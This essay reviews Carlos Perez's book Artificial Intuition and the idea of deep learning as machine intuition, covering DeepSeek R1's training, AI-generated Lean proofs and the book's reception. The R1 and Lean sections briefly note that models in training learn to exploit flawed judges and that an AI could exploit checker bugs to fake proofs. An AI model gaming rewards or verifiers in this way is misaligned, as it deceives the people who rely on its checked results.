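AlphaGo Zero suggests a general design with a learned part for intuition and a separate part for reasoning. Booch, Fabiano and colleagues argue for a design of this kind in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2020). They draw a "very loose parallel" between System 1 and machine learning, and between System 2 and methods based on logic, search and planning. A third component would monitor the system and decide when to switch to slow reasoning, for example when the fast part finds no answer, a mistake would be dangerous or someone will want an explanation. The paper sets out a research programme with many open questions and includes no working system. They also admit that the parallel has gaps, because human intuition includes a grasp of cause and effect that machine learning seemed to lack.

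Antikythera's *Generality*, a chapter of the online book *What Is Intelligence?*, takes the opposite view, that there may be only one system, which can answer in one shot or in many steps. Perez came to a similar view in 2020. The chapter cites experiments that gave language models puzzles designed to expose human biases. The models tended to take the same mistaken shortcuts as people when they answered immediately, but avoided many of the errors when they wrote out their steps. The network was the same in both cases. In the second, it produced intermediate results and used them as input before answering.

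These experiments show that one network can behave in both ways. They don't show that the brain works like this, since different processes can produce the same answers, as with 17 × 24. The chapter's account also explains more easily than Perez's what chains the steps together. In a language model, a simple loop adds each new word to the text and runs the network again, and the text serves as working memory. Engineers wrote that loop by hand, but it contains no rules of inference.

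### What a reasoning model learned

DeepSeek's R1 is a good test of the two positions because the company published its training method in detail. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from the base model and gave it no worked examples of reasoning to imitate at this stage. They asked it to write out its reasoning and then an answer. A program rewarded correct answers and the right format with equal weight, but did not grade the reasoning.

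The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. Ignoring the format reward, suppose 4 are right and score 1, and the other 12 are wrong and score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, which is about 1.73 for a right answer and −0.58 for a wrong one. Training then makes the words in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely, within limits that stop the model from changing too fast. DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, with 32 questions in each.

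The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised this to 86.7%. During training, its responses grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try alternatives. At one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often as it stopped to go back over earlier steps. Nobody had taught it to do this. Perez's phrase "accidental discovery" fits this behavior better than it fits the research as a whole, because the team had set up the training in the hope that new ways of reasoning would appear.

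R1-Zero supports the view that one system is enough. It had no search tree, no logic engine and no separate component to decide when to reason for longer. DeepSeek reports that R1 uses fewer tokens on simple problems and more on complex ones, so training produced a rough version of the switch that Booch and colleagues wanted engineers to design. It is rough because the model sometimes spends too many tokens on easy questions.

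The base model, however, had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including, as *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges, a significant amount of written-out reasoning. Some of the web pages in its training data contained answers generated by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning strengthened habits the model already showed occasionally, many of which came from people's written reasoning. The training also depended on exact checks. A program compared each mathematical answer with the known solution, and a compiler and tests could check code. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to judge these tasks because a model in training tends to learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

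One of R1-Zero's solutions shows why "intuition, not logic" is a false choice. To solve the equation √(*a* − √(*a* + *x*)) = *x*, it squared both sides to get *a* − √(*a* + *x*) = *x*². A trained network picked that step, in the same general way that the photo classifier picks "dog", but the step is also valid algebra. A system can therefore come up with a step by intuition and the step can still follow logically.

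### The proofs of November 2026

Mathematical proof is about as far from snap judgment as thinking gets, and AI systems now produce it at the highest level. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. Aaronson (2026) explains the conjecture in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The determinant of a 2 × 2 grid of numbers with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d* is *ad* − *bc*, and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger grids, the determinant can be computed efficiently by adding and multiplying, and the conjecture is that the permanent cannot.

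Anthropic's proof shows that for an *n* × *n* grid the number of operations must grow at least as fast as exp(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) for some constant *c* > 0. No polynomial number of operations is enough, because *n*^*k* equals exp(*k* log *n*), and *c*(log *n*)^(4/3) eventually outgrows *k* log *n* for any *k*. OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3, but leads to the same conclusion.

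Both proofs come with versions in Lean, a language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. Lean's checker is a very pure form of logic-based AI, a small core program that tests every step against fixed rules of inference and rejects the proof if any step fails.

The proofs count heavily against Perez's section title "Intuition Demolishes Logic", because the trained systems produced a chain of logical steps that a logic program accepts. The proofs also count against the old hope that written rules would be enough. Lean's rules can confirm a proof of VP ≠ VNP, but they don't provide a way to find one, and nobody found one for more than four decades.

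Lean therefore resembles the answer-checking program in R1's training more than the search in AlphaGo Zero, because it checks finished work, whereas the search helps choose each move. This role is important, though smaller than the one Booch and colleagues had in mind for logic. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that nobody has had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one have failed. He also wants Lean's remaining bugs fixed, because a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit them to "prove" something false.

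People can do the checking too. Also on 23 November, Khanna, Putterman and Song posted a fast new method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem open for decades. They wrote that AI generated the main ideas and that they verified and simplified the argument themselves.

A formal proof also changes the complaint that deep learning gives answers without reasons. The dog network gives no reasons, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge obtained from Anthropic's models includes every step and, at 17.4 million lines of Lean, is far more than anyone can take in. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to work out the ideas. A contributor to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) had already warned that machine proofs can pass every test and still lack the insight that people gain while working on a problem.

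Dependence on checkers is also the main limit on this route to AGI. Guo and colleagues expect machines to surpass people at any task that a reliable checker can judge, but they couldn't build one for tasks like writing. For those tasks, they relied on human-made examples and kept reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps, because with longer training the model could learn to exploit flaws in the learned judge that scored it. AGI would also have to handle tasks such as judging a novel or advising a friend, for which no checker like Lean exists.

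## How was the book received, and did it foresee generative AI?

Few readers have publicly reviewed or rated the book. On the reader-review site Goodreads, *Artificial Intuition* had ten ratings in January 2026: three five-star, four four-star, and one each of three, two and one stars. The average of 3.7 is respectable, but ten ratings are too few to make it meaningful. Another one-star rating would lower it to about 3.5. The bookseller ThriftBooks lists the paperback at $50 and shows no customer ratings.

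The only written review on Goodreads, from February 2018, is scathing. The reviewer thought the chapter and section headings sounded promising but found the book "a dog's breakfast", thrown together quickly and without logical development. The reviewer also thought it failed as the popular science Perez meant it to be. A reader on Amazon found the book badly written but useful.

Both readers criticize the writing and editing, but neither rejects the idea that deep learning is a kind of intuition. The complaint that the book was "thrown together quickly" is believable, since half the section titles had appeared in the Playbook eight weeks earlier. The complaint about logical development is a little more serious, because readers can't judge an argument they can't follow, but it doesn't show that the thesis is wrong.

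Searches of the web, a preprint server and a medical index found no review of the book in the press or a journal, and no scholarly work that cites it. Those searches were not exhaustive, so reviews or citations may exist. Johanssen and Wang (2021), in *Artificial Intuition in Tech Journalism on AI*, searched the newspaper database LexisNexis for the phrase "artificial intuition" from 2012 onward and got no results. A newspaper review of the book would almost certainly have included its title, so the papers in that database probably hadn't reviewed it when the search was run.

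### Scholars on Perez's essays

Scholars have responded to Perez's essays, however. Johanssen and Wang studied how technology websites wrote about artificial intuition between 2016 and 2019, and they discuss seven articles, including the February 2017 essay that KDnuggets reprinted. They quote Perez's remark that deep networks show behavior that "appears biological" and reply that it is "simplistic" to equate people and AI on the basis of appearances. This criticism is fair and addresses the weakest step in his argument.

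Their own account of the difference is less convincing. They say human intuition grows out of a person's biography and unconscious conflicts, whereas programmers would have to define an AI's intuition in code. But a deep network's judgments come from training, not hand-written rules, which is why Perez compared them with intuition.

Johanssen and Wang also raise a more practical worry. Because intuition is by definition hard to explain, a company could use the word to excuse a system it can't account for. For example, a bank might tell a rejected loan applicant that its model relied on intuition, instead of giving a reason.

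The fullest scholarly response is a March 2019 comment by Howard Gardner, the psychologist who proposed the theory of multiple intelligences. According to this theory, which he conceived around 1980, the mind has several distinct capacities, each of which works on its own kind of information, such as language, space, music or other people. Gardner's *Comment on "Three Cognitive Dimensions for Tracking Deep Learning Progress"* is a reply to an essay in which Perez sorted these intelligences under three dimensions of AI. Gardner doesn't mention the book, but the book has a six-page section called "Three Dimensions of Cognition", as does the Playbook.

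| Dimension | What it covers | Gardner's comparison | Intelligences Perez puts there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | The adaptive intelligence of living things | Learning by neural networks | Bodily, naturalistic, musical, interpersonal |
| Computational | Decision-making, in computers and people | Manipulating symbols | Spatial, logical |
| Social | Language, conventions and culture, for dealing with others | None | Verbal, intrapersonal |

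Gardner reproduces a diagram of the dimensions and cites a May 2017 paper as its source, so Perez may have taken the scheme from other researchers.

Gardner's main criticism is that the dimensions may confuse function (what a system is meant to accomplish) with mechanism (how it does so). The computational dimension suggests symbol manipulation, but it is about making decisions, which is a function. A neural network can also make decisions, even when an onlooker would guess that it was manipulating symbols. Likewise, a system can adapt without being a neural network. Gardner therefore asks how anyone would determine which form of intelligence is at work in a given case.

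DeepSeek's R1, released six years later, is a good example of his point because its algebra looks like symbol manipulation but comes from a neural network.

The same criticism applies to the book's thesis. "Intuition" mostly describes a function (quick judgment without stated reasons), while "deep learning" names a mechanism. A deep network can do things that are not intuition, such as writing out a proof. And a machine might show intuition through a different mechanism, like the one Monica Anderson was trying to build.

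Gardner would also have sorted the intelligences differently, with language and music under the computational dimension. Perez's placement of Gardner's two personal intelligences looks even odder, because he seems to have them the wrong way round. He puts interpersonal intelligence (understanding other people) under "autonomous" and intrapersonal intelligence (understanding oneself) under "social". One could argue in his defence that people read faces automatically but learn to describe themselves through language. But if a skill can move between dimensions this easily, the dimensions won't be much use for tracking progress.

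Still, Gardner was encouraging, though more about the question than about Perez's answer. He acknowledged that he might be missing something, applauded the attempt to work out what forms of thinking underlie human abilities, and hoped other researchers would join in.

### The claim to have predicted generative AI

Perez has since called *Artificial Intuition* "one of the very few that predicted today's Generative AI revolution" on his sales page for the book. As evidence, he says he wrote about the "zero-shot nature of language models" and "reversible diffusion models".

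Perez is right that zero-shot learning and diffusion models both became important. Zero-shot learning means doing a task without training on examples of it, and people rely on this whenever they ask a chatbot for something unusual. Diffusion models turn noise into images, and many of the best-known image generators use them. But researchers had published early versions of both before Perez's book came out.

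In November 2016, Google researchers described a single network that translated between many languages. Developers put a marker at the start of each sentence to specify the output language. One version, trained on Portuguese–English and English–Spanish examples, could translate Portuguese directly into Spanish, although its training data included no examples of that pair.

Diffusion models date from 2015, when Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and three colleagues adapted an idea from the physics of heat and disorder. In a common form of the method, the computer takes a training image and adds a little noise at each step. If *x* is the brightness of one point, a step replaces it with

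√(1 − β) · *x* + √β · ε,

where ε is a random number and β sets the amount of noise. With β = 0.02, each step multiplies what remains of the original by √0.98, or about 0.99. After 500 steps only 0.98²⁵⁰ of it is left, about 0.6%, and the image is practically pure noise. A network learns to undo these steps one at a time. To make a new picture, the computer starts from fresh noise and runs the network backwards through all 500.

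"Reversible" is a loose description, because the noise destroys the original image and the network then produces a different one that could plausibly have been in the training set.

Perez invented neither technique and doesn't claim to have. To have predicted generative AI, he would need to have written in 2017, for example, that language models would soon handle many kinds of tasks they weren't trained for, or that diffusion would overtake the image generators of the day. Those were mostly generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another tries to spot the fakes. The sales page includes no such forecast. Perez says there only that he "wrote about" the two developments, which is a weaker claim than having predicted what they would lead to.

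The contents list doesn't show whether the book foresaw generative AI. No section title names zero-shot learning or diffusion. Zero-shot learning might come under "Generalization", which is four pages long. Diffusion would fit "Non-Equilibrium Information Dynamics", an eight-page section whose title echoes the 2015 paper *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*. Any forecasts may be in "A Roadmap for Deep Learning". *Artificial Intuition* has no section called "Near Term Predictions", though *The Deep Learning AI Playbook* had a four-page one.

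Some evidence also suggests that Perez did not foresee the progress in language. In February 2017, three months after the Google paper, he still listed transfer learning and multitask learning among the abilities that researchers lacked the building blocks for. He may have changed his mind by December. But one translation system was still far from a language model that could attempt almost any task in words, and few people saw how far the approach would go until OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019.

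It is more plausible that Perez picked out early work that later mattered. Noticing diffusion in 2017 would have shown good judgment, since most researchers on image generation were working on adversarial networks. How much credit he deserves depends on how many other ideas he promoted, because a writer who gets two ideas right out of 50 has shown less foresight than one who gets two right out of three. The book also has sections on the holographic principle, imaginary numbers and sand piles, none of which became a basis of generative AI. Perez also made his claim after the outcome was known, so he could choose which passages to point to.

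Any foresight in the book probably didn't come from its central thesis. In *Artificial Intelligence or Artificial Intuition?*, the blogger daveshap (2020) starts from nearly the same idea but is far less impressed with deep learning. The post, published in December 2020 after OpenAI had released GPT-3, describes deep networks as intuition machines but not intelligent ones. It acknowledges progress towards zero-shot performance but denies that this amounts to AGI, because GPT-3 had no memory of its own output and couldn't explain it. So people can compare deep learning to intuition and still expect very different things from it. Perez presumably learned about zero-shot translation and diffusion by following the research.

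### The spread of the idea

The idea has done much better than the book. In December 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the main developers of deep learning, spoke at the Nobel banquet after sharing the physics prize. He said the new AI "excels at modeling human intuition rather than human reasoning", according to the transcript in BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing "short-term profits"*.

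That is close to Perez's thesis, but there is no sign that Hinton got it from him. Hinton names no source in the speech, and he would not have needed a popular book to learn what neural networks are good at. Anderson and Kahneman had both made the connection before the book came out. The contrast with reasoning dated quickly, as DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 the month after the speech.

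Other writers reached similar conclusions independently. Falchi (2019), in *About Deep Learning, Intuition and Thinking*, makes much the same comparison, but his only two references are to Simon and Kahneman. A French thesis, *Artificial intelligence and intuition*, attributes the comparison to the inventors of deep learning and links the renewed interest in intuition to successes such as AlphaGo's.

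Kronman's *Intuition Machines* (2020) has almost the same name as Perez's blog but doesn't cite him. It builds on the philosopher Paul Virilio's "vision machines" and N. Katherine Hayles's work on nonconscious thought. Kronman treats an output such as "89% apple" as a hunch that a machine passes to a person, who needs time to doubt it. One of her examples is VFRAME, a program that searches online videos for illegal munitions. Human rights researchers check each video it flags against the time, the location and satellite images before using it as evidence.

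Bas and Dörfler (2024) oppose the idea, concluding in *Can AI have intuition?* that AI cannot currently have intuition. They describe human intuition as rapid, independent of logic, impossible for the person to explain, concerned with the whole picture, accompanied by a feeling of certainty, and spontaneous. They argue that AI has none of these six features in the relevant sense. For example, AI is fast only because it carries out its steps quickly, whereas human intuition skips the steps.

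Gardner's distinction between function and mechanism is a problem for this argument. A person's intuition seems to skip the steps because the person isn't aware of any, but many neurons have to fire before the answer arrives. Bas and Dörfler are comparing how intuition feels to a person with how a network works. Their stronger argument is that feeling sure means something only in a being that can also doubt, and that a classifier's score of 0.67 for "dog" involves neither certainty nor doubt. They don't cite Perez either.

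The book may have influenced people who didn't cite it, because people often pick up a phrase without remembering where they read it. But the readers who can be traced came to Perez through his free essays. Johanssen and Wang took their articles from the first four pages of Google results for "artificial intuition" and similar searches, so his February 2017 essay was fairly easy to find in 2019 and 2020. Gardner was also responding to something Perez had posted online.
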